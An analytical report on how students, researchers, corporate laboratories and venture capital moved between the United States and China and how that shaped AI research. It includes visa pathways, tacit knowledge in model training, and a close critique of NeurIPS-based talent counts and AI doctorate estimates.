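# Researchers, students and venture capital between the United States and China, and their part in AI progress

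## What moved between the American and Chinese AI communities, and when

The United States and China are the two largest centres of artificial intelligence research, and people and money have moved between them since the late 1970s. Chinese students went to American universities in large numbers. Many stayed to work, and others took home what they had learned. American companies opened research laboratories in Beijing. American investors funded young Chinese technology companies, and Chinese investors later did the same in the United States. Researchers from the two countries also write papers together more often than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

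Students moved almost entirely from China to the United States. Researchers went the same way at first, and some later returned. Most of the corporate laboratories opened across the border were American ones in China. Capital flowed in both directions, and each direction peaked in a different year. The best long-run totals for enrolment and investment cover all subjects and industries, so they show clearly when students and money moved but only roughly how much of that movement involved AI.

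### From 1978 to 2026

On 23 June 1978 Deng Xiaoping, then China's vice premier, told education officials that he wanted to send more students abroad. Chiculture's *China's Overseas Students* dates the whole movement from that instruction. John Thomson, an American diplomat in Beijing that year, dates the opening to a month earlier, when President Carter's national security adviser visited. In *Restarting Educational Exchanges with China after the Cultural Revolution* (2022), Thomson writes that Chinese officials surprised an American science delegation in July by offering to send 500 scientists and scholars at China's expense. The two governments negotiated a memorandum in October. In December, after they announced diplomatic relations, Deng ordered the first 50 to be in America before 1 January. A group of 52 flew out on 26 December, and all but one returned on schedule.

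The number of Chinese students and scholars in the United States soon outgrew the official programme. By October 1981 there were more than 8,000, many of them privately funded. The exchange was lopsided from the beginning: for 1979 Washington could afford to sponsor only twelve Americans to study in China. Security screening also dates from the beginning. During the 1978 negotiations Thomson met American security and intelligence agencies to discuss which research topics to close to Chinese visitors, and together they devised a two-page form to accompany each visa application.

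Nearly 5.2 million Chinese people studied abroad between 1978 and 2017, and more than 80% of them returned, according to SHINE's *Building a Sino-US cultural relations' bridge*. These figures cover all countries and subjects, including one-year master's courses, so they are a poor guide to what people with American doctorates in AI did.

Laboratories came next. IBM opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1995, its first in a developing country according to Yicai Global's *IBM to Shake Up China R&D Labs*. Microsoft followed in 1998 with a laboratory for speech, vision and language research. Histories of Chinese AI usually start with the Microsoft laboratory.

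Venture capital, the money that funds put into young companies in exchange for shares, arrived in the early 2000s and grew quickly after 2014. *Two-Way Street* (Hanemann, Rosen and colleagues, 2021), which tracked individual deals, found that venture investment peaked in both directions in 2018, at $19.6 billion from the United States to China and $4.7 billion from China to the United States. Chinese direct investment, which covers acquisitions and new facilities, had peaked at $45 billion in 2016.

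The United States then introduced restrictions. In 2018 Congress let CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, review some stakes below the old 10% threshold. The same year the Justice Department began the China Initiative, which investigated Chinese researchers in the United States until 2022. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes the initiative as heavily criticised. In 2020 Proclamation 10043 barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-connected institutions from entering the country.

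These measures can't account for all of the decline in investment, because some of it came first. Chinese direct investment had already dropped to $29 billion in 2017, which Hanemann and colleagues attribute to both Beijing's controls on money leaving the country and American pushback. American venture investment in China fell to $5 billion in 2019 and $2.5 billion in 2020, years before Washington restricted outbound investment in AI. The whole Chinese market was shrinking at the time. Chinese technology companies raised money in more than 15,000 rounds in 2017 and 2018, and in about 4,000 in 2020.

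Student numbers began to fall later. Chinese enrolment in the United States peaked at about 373,000 in the 2019/20 academic year and has fallen in each of the six years since, according to *赴美留学生正在减少，多国学子开始转投中国*, a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). By 2025/26 it was 254,458, as Childs (2026) reported for the Institute of International Education, which publishes the yearly count. IBM closed its Beijing laboratory in January 2021.

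### Why movement matters in a field that publishes its papers

AI researchers publish a great deal, and people in Beijing and Boston can read the same papers and often download the same code and models, so it isn't obvious why a researcher's location should matter. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI inventors draw heavily on recent American work, which they can do without traveling to the United States.

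The usual answer is that some knowledge is hard to write down. People pick up this tacit knowledge by working beside someone who already has it. Training a large language model is a good example of work that relies on it.

During training, a computer cluster adjusts a model's billions of numerical settings, called parameters, over hundreds of thousands of small steps. At each step it measures the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss should fall gradually, but sometimes it jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. Many spikes vanish within a few steps, but others damage the model so badly that the team has to go back to a saved copy and repeat that part of the training. *ZClip* (2025) reports that one team needed 30 extra days to deal with spikes in a model with 65 billion parameters, and that another had to return to a saved copy after each of more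 than 20 spikes while training a model with 540 billion.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of such a run. The developers trained a model of 375 billion parameters over 450,000 steps and rewound it by more than 250 steps on 40 occasions, once by more than 4,000. The size of the gradient, the signal that sets each adjustment, was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, so the team wrote an automatic monitor. It rewinds the run when the loss stays above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeds 1.2 in at least one of them. Others can copy the rule, but its thresholds fit only that run, and the developers note that they need retuning whenever the normal range of the loss shifts. The number of rewinds also differed between two smaller models trained on identical data in identical order, with the 7-billion-parameter model needing 43 and the 32-billion-parameter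 model 13.

People learn which spikes to ignore, and what to change when the same one keeps coming back, by sitting through several training runs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) says that papers present the recipe that worked and leave out the debugging and the dead ends. The Hugging Face team restarted one run after a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The playbook calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model a year.

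A company can gain some of this experience by hiring people who have it, which economists call *learning by hiring*. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites older studies in which firms gained technical know-how by recruiting engineers from better-informed rivals. Contracts do little to stop this. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can protect a particular file or formula, but as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues, they don't cover the general skill that an employee takes to the next job.

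This argument has two limits. Know-how eventually gets written down, including by Chinese teams. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the Ling models, describes skipping an update that a spike would have spoiled and feeding the same data back in later. A team can also build up experience at home by training often, and Hugging Face's examples of teams that got good this way are Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese. So the main benefit of hiring a researcher who moves is probably saved time and fewer failed runs, rather than knowledge the new employer could never have worked out. How much time such a hire saves is an empirical question.

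### From student visa to permanent residence

Whether a Chinese graduate ends up working in an American or a Chinese laboratory depends partly on a sequence of permits. A student enters the United States on a temporary visa tied to the course. After graduation, Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets the graduate work in his or her field for a year on the same visa. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can extend this to three years in total.

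During that time the graduate needs an employer to apply on their behalf for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Congress caps new H-1Bs for companies at 85,000 a year, and the government selects among the applicants when applications exceed the cap. Universities are exempt. The visa lasts three years and can normally be renewed once. Permanent residence, the green card, usually requires an employer to sponsor the graduate again. The law limits the share of green cards that can go to people born in any one country each year, so Chinese applicants often wait for years.

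The first job after a degree depends on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which an administration can change by rewriting regulations. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student's first OPT application. The standard enrolment count includes people on OPT. Of the 254,458 Chinese students it counted in 2025/26, 61,545 had finished their courses and were in OPT jobs.

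### How a venture fund works

Limited partners, such as pension funds and university endowments, supply nearly all of a venture fund's money. The general partner, a firm of professional investors, supplies about 1% and makes all the decisions. *Engineering a Venture Capital Market* (Gilson 2002) explains that the law on limited partnerships keeps the limited partners out of day-to-day management, including choosing which companies to back.

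The managers of a $100 million venture fund collect a fee of about $2 million a year. If they sell the fund's holdings for $300 million, they also keep roughly a fifth of the $200 million profit. Funds usually close after ten years, so managers need their companies to go public or find a buyer by then. Most of the companies disappoint. NYU Entrepreneurial Institute's *Understanding VC Fund Structure & Economics* (2025) tells founders to expect one or two in ten to produce nearly all of the returns.

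Venture fund managers release money in stages as a company meets its targets, often take seats on its board, help to run the business and lend it their reputation with customers and recruits. An American fund that invested in a Chinese startup could therefore pass on know-how as well as money.

The structure makes it hard to say what counts as American money. Hanemann and colleagues go by who ultimately owns or controls the investing firm, so an American endowment's money in a fund with Chinese managers counts as Chinese. They also divide each round equally among its investors. If one of four investors in a $100 million round is American, they record $25 million of American money, whatever that investor paid. Their totals are careful estimates, and the AI share is less precise.

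### Why the effects are hard to measure

If researchers who moved from Beijing to California publish better papers than those who stayed, California could have improved their work. American universities could equally have admitted the strongest applicants, who would have done well anywhere. This second possibility is selection bias, meaning that the groups differed before the move. The bias is a concern in AI too. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of moves from universities to companies, found that the people most likely to go were young, highly cited and already at leading institutions.

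Selection bias is an even bigger problem in measuring the effect of investment, because a fund manager's job is to pick companies that will succeed. Much of the American money in the 2017–2018 boom went into very large funding rounds for companies that were already huge, such as ByteDance and Ant Financial. Comparing them with startups that never had an American investor would show very little about what American investors contributed.

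One common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a similar group that it did not affect. In an invented example, a new visa rule keeps out some Chinese doctoral students. One set of American laboratories had relied on such students, and another had not. The figures are papers per laboratory per year.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
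|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that relied on Chinese students | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| Other laboratories | 10 | 15 | +5 |

The estimated effect of the rule is a loss of two papers a year at the affected laboratories. Their output rose by three papers, from 20 to 23, while output at the other laboratories rose by five. Had the affected laboratories also gained five, they would have reached 25. Comparing them only with the other laboratories, or only with their own earlier output, hides this loss because they still publish more than the others and more than they used to.

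The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years and hope that the pattern would have held. The result also depends on whether change is measured in papers or in percentages. The other laboratories grew by half. If the affected ones would also have grown by half, they would have reached 30 papers, and the loss is seven papers instead of two. The estimate also goes wrong if students whom the rule turned away from the affected laboratories joined the others, because the comparison group then gains from the rule.

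Chinese undergraduates are a poor comparison group for measuring the effect of Proclamation 10043, which applies to graduate students and researchers, because undergraduates had reasons of their own to stay away from the United States. *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已*, a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the number of Chinese graduate students in the United States fell from about 137,000 to 114,000 between 2019/20 and 2025/26, while the number of undergraduates fell from about 148,000 to 75,000. Comparing the two declines would wrongly imply that the proclamation added 50,000 graduate students. A better comparison would set graduates of the Chinese universities that the proclamation targets against graduates of similar universities that it doesn't.

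## Counting AI researchers by origin and workplace

Visa and enrolment statistics don't identify AI researchers, so people who want to know how many Chinese-trained AI researchers work in the United States have to build a list. Most start with people with papers accepted at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large annual machine-learning meeting that rejects about three in four submissions. They count anyone with an accepted paper as a top-tier researcher.

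The best-known counts follow the procedure in MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. MacroPolo was a think tank at the Paulson Institute that closed in 2025. Damien Ma, who had run it, took the project to Carnegie China. In September 2026 he and Binyi Yang published a count of the 2025 conference in Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

### From author list to percentage

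MacroPolo randomly sampled 186 of the 2,671 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2022 and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. It recorded where each author took their first degree, where they earned or were pursuing their highest graduate degree, and who employed them. MacroPolo treated the country of the first degree as the author's "origin". It recorded the employer's location and headquarters separately, because a researcher at Tencent's American office works in the United States for a Chinese company.

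The career of Kaiming He, a computer scientist known for a much-cited 2015 paper on image recognition, shows how the rules apply. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate in Hong Kong, joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and now holds posts at MIT and Google DeepMind. His first degree makes him Chinese-origin. His doctorate also counts as Chinese, because MacroPolo includes Hong Kong in China. While he was at Microsoft, he would have counted as working in China for an American organisation. Today he counts as working in the United States. When an author has two employers, MacroPolo uses the email address printed on the paper.

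MacroPolo reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence for its sample, roughly the margin for a random sample of 186 people. A random sample of 867 people would have a margin of about 3 points. The wider margin is more appropriate because co-authors often work in the same laboratory, so five co-authors provide much less information than five unrelated researchers would.

The team also looked up all 955 people who wrote the 190 papers chosen for oral presentation at the 2022 conference, about 2% of submissions. Counting everyone avoids sampling error, but this "most elite" group is hard to compare with that of 2019, which was more exclusive because the conference gave talks to only 0.5% of submissions.

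### The results from 2009 to 2025

MacroPolo's earliest studies were rougher. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) estimated that the number of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later. Of roughly 2,800 such authors over the whole period, about three-quarters were working outside China, including about 1,700 in the United States. The last figure has a margin of error of 23%, so the true number could be between 1,300 and 2,100.

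MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) used surnames to estimate how many authors at the 2018 conference were Chinese-born. It found 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames among 3,824, looked up 69 of them, and estimated that 955 of all authors, a quarter, were Chinese-born. Of these, 59% worked or studied at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. The article also estimated that 78% of those who had finished graduate school in the United States were still at American institutions, but that figure is based on 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed.

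The later counts looked up authors of every background, which makes them easier to line up.

| Conference | Count | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo, 675 authors | 29% | 20% | 59% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo, 867 authors | 47% | 18% | 42% | 28% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment, 10,280 authors | 57% | 13% | 34% | 41% |

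The 2019 and 2022 workplace shares come from the charts in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which MIT Technology Review (2024) described. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* reported the American-origin shares for those years.

In six years the United States went from employing more than five times as many top-tier researchers as China to employing fewer, though the number in the United States almost certainly rose. MacroPolo's 2022 sample had 4.7 authors per paper, which implies at most about 12,500 authors at that year's NeurIPS, since people with several papers are counted more than once. About 5,200 of them, or 42%, worked in the United States. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors, of whom 34%, or about 8,800, worked there. The same calculation for China gives an increase from about 3,500 to 10,400. The American group therefore grew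 by more than half in three years, while the Chinese group tripled.

Roughly half of China's gain came from a growing supply of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees, and half from a larger proportion of them working in China. Few people with foreign first degrees move there, so the share of authors working in China is close to the share with a Chinese first degree multiplied by the proportion of those people who work in China. Carnegie's figures give 46% times 57%, or 26%, for 2022, and 57% times 69%, or 39%, for 2025. If the proportion of Chinese graduates working in China had stayed at 57%, China's share would still have reached 32%. 凤凰网 overstates the role of improved retention by calling it the real reversal.

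China's expansion of AI teaching would be expected to increase its supply of AI researchers. According to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, the country has added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, over 300 of them at its most elite universities.

The 69% includes everyone with a Chinese first degree who works in China, many of whom never left, so it is not the proportion of emigrants who returned. The 2022 and 2025 figures also cover different groups of authors. Finding out whether individuals move requires following the same people over time, as Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) did with 100 researchers in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

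The movement of researchers between the two countries remains very one-sided. In 2025 there were 30 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States for every American-origin researcher working in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure appears to be the number of traced authors working in a country minus the number who took a first degree there (for China, about 4,170 minus about 5,900). The figures would therefore cover moves made over many years rather than in a single year, and a researcher who left Beijing in 1995 would count the same as one who left in 2024.

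Chinese-trained researchers have also become a larger part of the American workforce while the American share of the total shrank. They made up 38% of top-tier researchers at American institutions in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie count shows a rise of four points since then.

### Two different figures for 2022

The Carnegie count compares its 2025 results with 2022 figures that have 46% of top-tier researchers working in the United States and 27% in China. MacroPolo had published 42% and 28% for the same conference. Rounding can't explain the difference, since The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the Carnegie shares as 46.4% and 27.1%.

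A change of denominator, such as leaving out people whose workplace nobody could find, can't explain the difference either. It would raise both shares in the same proportion, but the Chinese share went down. Applied to MacroPolo's 867 authors, the new percentages put about 38 more people in the United States and 8 fewer in China, so the other 30 must have come from the counts for third countries.

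Assigning people to the country of their employer's headquarters would produce roughly that pattern. Google, Meta and Microsoft researchers in London, Paris, Zurich and Montreal would all be counted under the United States. So would Microsoft's Beijing staff, partly offset by Americans working for Chinese companies. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) counts 714 Microsoft AI researchers in China, 29% of the company's total, so the choice between workplace and headquarters can greatly change the count for a single employer. MacroPolo recorded both locations for every author, and its 2018 study assigned Microsoft's Beijing researchers to the United States.

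This is an inference from the arithmetic, and other explanations are possible. Ma and Yang say they kept to the earlier method. Their 2022 share of Chinese-origin researchers is also lower than MacroPolo's, 46% against 47%, and headquarters have no bearing on where someone took a first degree, although rounding might account for the difference. They might have dropped 2022 authors with incomplete histories, but raising 42% to 46.4% that way would mean removing about 80 people, nearly all of them working outside the United States, which seems unlikely. A fresh sample is more plausible, because a four-point difference is well within MacroPolo's margin of error.

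The American share fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025 measured from Carnegie's baseline, but by 8 points measured from MacroPolo's. China's share rose by 13 or 14 points with either baseline. Comparing MacroPolo's 59% for 2019 with Carnegie's 46% for 2022 would mix two series that may define "working in the United States" differently.

If the headquarters explanation is right and the 2025 figures use the same rule, the 34% includes some people who live in Beijing or London. The share of researchers physically in the United States would be even lower.

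### The 60% of authors nobody traced

The 2025 count solves the problem of small samples. Ma and Yang used AI tools to process career histories that researchers had entered on OpenReview, the website through which NeurIPS receives and reviews submissions. Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) explains that people checked the results and that the study traced only authors with full histories, from first degree to current employer. That left 10,280 authors, or 40% of the total, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). A random sample of that size would have a margin of error under one percentage point.

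MacroPolo picked papers at random and then tracked down their authors, but this sample isn't random. It includes only authors with complete profiles and leaves out about 15,400 others. Someone who lists only posts held since their doctorate has no recorded first degree, and so no recorded origin. Established professors may leave out an old degree more often than students do, and company staff may neglect profiles they rarely need. If either habit is more common in one country, the shares will be skewed.

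The traced group contains about 4,170 authors working in China, 3,520 in the United States and 2,590 elsewhere. The table shows what the full list of 25,677 authors would look like if tracing had worked better in China than in the United States, or the reverse.

| Share of authors traced | Working in China | Working in the US | Working elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% in both countries | 41% | 34% | 25% |
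| 45% in China, 35% in the US | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| 35% in China, 45% in the US | 46% | 30% | 23% |

The United States is still ahead in the second row. The two countries would be tied if authors in China were about 19% more likely to have a full profile than authors in the United States, for instance 43% against 36%. A gap of that size would not be unusual in self-reported data.

It is fairly safe to say that China has closed most of the gap with the United States in top-tier researchers since 2022, but much less safe to say that it has taken the lead. On Carnegie's figures, the United States had 1.7 times as many top-tier researchers as China in 2022. For that ratio to have held in 2025, authors in China would have to be about twice as likely as those in the United States to have a full profile.

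Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) collected the affiliations of authors on every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025. This requires no career history, so it offers a check on the untraced authors. KrASIA reported that Tsinghua ranked first in their data, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the Carnegie ranking, Peking University is first, Tsinghua second and the South Korean university KAIST third. Google, which ranked first in 2022, is outside the top three.

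This could mean that Google's researchers are less likely to have full profiles, in which case the 34% for the United States is probably too low. The rankings may also differ because of how each team counted. MacroPolo divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so an institution that supplies one author in ten gets a tenth of the credit. The rankings also depend on whether Google and Google DeepMind count as one employer or two. They are therefore a reason to suspect that company researchers are underrepresented, but they don't prove it.

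The Carnegie count covers 5,823 papers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives an official figure of 5,290 accepted papers out of 21,575 submissions, but only for the main track. The other 533 probably came through smaller tracks, such as the one for datasets and benchmarks.

### Origin, nationality and Hong Kong

These counts use a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for origin, which misclassifies people who went abroad for college. The computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan and went to Princeton, so she would be counted as American-origin. A South Korean who took a first degree at Tsinghua would be counted as Chinese-origin. For its 2018 study, MacroPolo used an author's high school where it could find one, and warned that Chinese-born students who went to American colleges would otherwise be counted as American.

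The first error probably matters more now, because American universities taught so many Chinese undergraduates before enrolment fell. Those who went on to write NeurIPS papers are counted as American-origin in every row of the table above. American-based authors therefore probably include more Chinese nationals than Chinese-origin researchers, though nobody has measured the difference.

MacroPolo sometimes treats the country of a researcher's first degree as their nationality. Its 2023 summary says that 42% of top-tier researchers were "foreign nationals" working in another country, down 13 points from 2019. The underlying data cover degrees and employers, so the figure describes people working outside the country of their first degree. Some of them may have become citizens of the country where they work.

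China's share also depends on whether a study counts Hong Kong as part of China, as MacroPolo does. The South China Morning Post reported on another large AI conference where Hong Kong supplied 7.7% of the papers and the United States about 32%. Adding Hong Kong's papers to the mainland's raised China's share above half. A difference of seven or eight points is larger than the Chinese lead in 2025, so this is the first thing to check when comparing two studies.

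"Workplace" is also a loose term. The 2018 study described it as where authors "study or work today", so a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts toward the American total without having taken a job there, and one at Peking University counts toward the Chinese total. The shares therefore partly reflect where doctoral students are enrolled, and those students may later move.

### Researchers whom the conference misses

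The balance between the two countries depends on how "AI researcher" is defined. Digital Science, a company that sells research data, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. That is a ratio of 3.6 to one, compared with 1.2 to one in the NeurIPS count. The TMTPost article reports a similar total for China, 52,000 in 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015.

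The United States does better when the count is limited to more selective groups. Ten of the 113 authors of oral presentations at NeurIPS 2018 were Chinese-born, and all ten were at American institutions or about to join one. Among all authors, a third of the Chinese-born were at Chinese institutions. In the 2022 count, the United States was still far ahead as a workplace for the top 2%. MacroPolo noticed the same tendency in studies based on citations, where China's share grows as the threshold for inclusion falls. Which country has more AI researchers therefore depends on the threshold, and having a NeurIPS paper is a middling one among several.

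Who passes that threshold also depends on who chooses to submit. With an acceptance rate of about 25%, a paper has to rank in roughly the top quarter of that year's submissions. Submissions roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, and if much of that growth came from Chinese universities, some of the growth in Chinese authorship reflects greater interest in this conference. The counts don't distinguish this from an increase in the number of able researchers.

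Many people who build AI systems never write conference papers. In *Technical Tiers*, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni sorted a sample of 1.6 million people in 31 countries into non-technical staff, software developers and deep-learning specialists. A count of NeurIPS authors would include only a small part of the last group. It may leave out the engineers who keep long training runs going and who hold much of the tacit knowledge that makes hiring valuable.

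The more serious gap is at the leading companies. Researchers at laboratories that keep their methods secret have little to submit, so they drop out of the count even if their work is more advanced than anything at the conference. Information about these companies' staff is fragmentary. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, as 凤凰网 reported. That is well under half the share of American-based NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree, even though counting any degree is a looser test. On a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, however, half were from China.

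Given this evidence, the NeurIPS share can't be used as an estimate for any one company. It probably overstates the role of Chinese-trained researchers at OpenAI and understates it at Meta. Chinese companies that publish little may also employ returnees whom no conference count would include.

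## Chinese students in American AI programmes

American AI companies find most of their immigrant staff at American universities. About 70% of the people they sponsored for a green card had studied at one, according to a 2019 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Chinese scientists were following this route long before the AI boom. In 2003 about 325,000 scientists and engineers born in China, Hong Kong or Macau lived in the United States, and around three-quarters of them had at least one American degree, according to Gaulé and Piacentini's *Immigration and Innovation* (2015).

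Undergraduates and master's students are mostly customers of the university, while doctoral students are closer to junior employees, because the university usually pays them and they produce research while they learn.

### Enrolment by degree

In 2025/26, 82% of international undergraduates relied mainly on their own or their family's money and 13% on an American university, according to 虎嗅网's article on the annual Open Doors count. Among graduate students, the shares were 54% and 41%. These figures cover all nationalities, and the graduate figures combine master's and doctoral students. Growth rates in the same article imply that about 157,000 of the 423,000 international graduate students, or 37%, were working towards a doctorate. That is close to the 41% who relied mainly on university funding, as one would expect if universities pay nearly all their doctoral students and few of their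 master's students.

Chinese enrolment has changed differently at each level. The table gives Open Doors figures, rounded to the nearest hundred, from IIE's *Open Doors Fact Sheet* (2012), Open Doors' *2021 Fact Sheet* (2021), Open Doors (2023) and Childs.

| Academic year | Undergraduates | Graduate students | Non-degree | Working on OPT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011/12 | 74,500 | 88,500 | 12,600 | 18,400 | 194,000 |
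| 2019/20 (peak) | 148,200 | 137,100 | 15,900 | 71,400 | 372,500 |
| 2021/22 | 109,500 | 123,200 | 6,200 | 51,200 | 290,100 |
| 2025/26 | 74,600 | 114,000 | 4,300 | 61,500 | 254,500 |

The number of Chinese undergraduates doubled in eight years and then fell back to its starting level in the next six. Undergraduates account for more than 60% of the total fall in Chinese student numbers since the peak. Graduate numbers fell much less and are still well above their 2011/12 level.

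Open Doors doesn't publish separate master's and doctoral totals for Chinese students, but the federal government counts doctorates. *Top 10 countries or economies of origin of temporary visa holders*, a table from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, shows that Chinese citizens on temporary visas, including those from Hong Kong, earned 4,653 American doctorates in science and engineering in 2014, 5,755 in 2019 and 6,116 in 2024. The number of doctorates was therefore still growing several years after enrolment began to fall.

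Timing partly explains this. A doctorate takes five or six years, so most people who finished in 2024 had started before the peak, and any drop in entrants after 2020 is only now affecting the number of graduates. Computer science already shows the same lag for students of all nationalities. Among the US and Canadian departments that report every year to the Computing Research Association's survey, computer science doctorates rose 16% to a record in 2025, while the number of new doctoral students fell 15%.

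Master's enrolment reacts much faster. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that enrolment in computing master's programmes, again for all nationalities, fell by a quarter in one year.

Chinese students in the United States have shifted strongly towards AI-related subjects. Between 2012/13 and 2025/26, the share studying business fell from 29% to 10.7%, while the share studying mathematics and computer science rose from 11.2% to 23.3%, according to 虎嗅网. Applied to the totals, those shares mean that the number in mathematics and computer science rose from about 26,000 to 59,000, although total Chinese enrolment grew by only 8%. The headline total therefore exaggerates the decline in the flow of potential AI researchers. However, the number in these subjects has begun to fall. Simon (2026) estimated it at about 62,800 for 2024/25 in *Competition for US–China Talent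 Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank.

### The doctorate as an apprenticeship

Gaulé and Piacentini write that in a chemistry laboratory the professor raises grants, chooses the research questions, designs projects and interprets results, while the students run the experiments. Each student picks an adviser in the first year and normally stays in that laboratory until graduation, which takes a median of six years. The student who did most of the work on a paper is its first author, and the professor is its last. About 42% of chemistry doctoral students live mainly on research assistantships, which professors pay for out of their grants. Another 42% live mainly on teaching assistantships and 8% on fellowships.

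A machine-learning group works in much the same way, with training runs in place of chemical reactions. The student writes the code, trains the models and compares them with earlier methods. The adviser looks at the results and asks whether the comparison was fair or whether the gain would hold up with a different random starting point, and the student runs the experiments again.

Much of what the student learns this way is tacit knowledge. Over several years the student learns which problems are worth a year's work, when to drop one, and how to tell a real improvement from a lucky run. The student also gets to know co-authors, the adviser's former students, and managers at companies that take interns. Simon argues that students who go home often keep those ties, which later help trade, investment and informal communication between the two countries.

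Chinese doctoral students contribute research to American laboratories and help teach undergraduate courses. The median computing department awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, or roughly one per professor every two years, so a single strong student can produce a large part of a small group's output. The teaching matters because computing has grown so quickly. Universities get these benefits whatever the students do after graduation. Most stay in the United States, so the country also benefits from their later work.

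### How many Chinese AI doctorates a year

There is no official count of Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in AI. The closest substitute is the *AI Talent Report*, which the White House Council of Economic Advisers published in January 2025. The council classed 154 of the 2,320 subjects in the federal list of degrees as relevant to AI software or hardware. In 2022, students who were not American citizens received 11% of the bachelor's degrees in those subjects and 59% of the doctorates. (The report's summary says "nearly half" of doctorates, but the share is above 50% in its own data for every year since 2003.) In other subjects, the foreign share of doctorates has stayed at around 20%.

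The council's broad list includes mechanical and chemical engineering, because people with those degrees may help to make chips. The 59% therefore mostly describes people who will never train a model. The foreign share is higher in fields closer to AI. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* shows that in 2024 temporary visa holders earned 58% of doctorates in computer and information sciences as a whole, 64% in artificial intelligence (190 of 295) and 70% in data mining and machine learning (155 of 220).

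CSET, which also used a wide definition, estimated earlier that about 44,000 international students a year earned master's degrees in AI-related fields and about 3,000 earned doctorates.

None of these figures separates Chinese students from other foreign students, but federal tables allow an estimate. In 2024 temporary visa holders earned 16,773 American doctorates in science and engineering, and Chinese citizens earned 6,116 of them, or 36.5%. The estimate assumes that Chinese citizens' share of temporary visa holders' doctorates is the same in AI, and it depends heavily on how an AI doctorate is defined.

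| What counts as an AI doctorate | Temporary visa holders a year | Chinese citizens, at 36.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Degree field is artificial intelligence, or data mining and machine learning | 345 | 126 |
| 28% of all computing doctorates | 596 | 217 |
| All computing doctorates | 2,130 | 777 |
| CSET's AI-related fields, late 2010s | 3,000 | 1,094 |

"Computing" here includes the main computer science category, computer engineering, interdisciplinary computer science, and data mining and machine learning. The 28% is the share of new computing doctorates with a specialism in AI or machine learning, according to a recent Computing Research Association survey reported by Inside Higher Ed. That figure predates the 2024 degrees, and the specialism has remained the most popular since. If the share had reached half by 2024, the figure in the second row would be about 390 Chinese citizens instead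 of 217.

The 36.5% could also be wrong, because some nationalities concentrate in computing more than others. Each ten-point change in the Chinese share would change the figure in the second row by about 60 people. The estimate also leaves out Chinese citizens who already had green cards when they graduated.

The conference counts offer a rough check. If the authors whom the Carnegie researchers traced are typical, about 3,700 people with a Chinese first degree and an American workplace had papers at NeurIPS 2025. At 126 graduates a year, American universities would need almost thirty years to produce that many. This is partly because some authors are still doctoral students and others arrived with doctorates from elsewhere. Even so, the first row looks much too low, because many AI researchers have degrees labelled computer science, electrical engineering or statistics. The last row is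 probably too high, because most people in "AI-related fields" don't specialise in AI. A few hundred graduates a year seems the most reasonable estimate.

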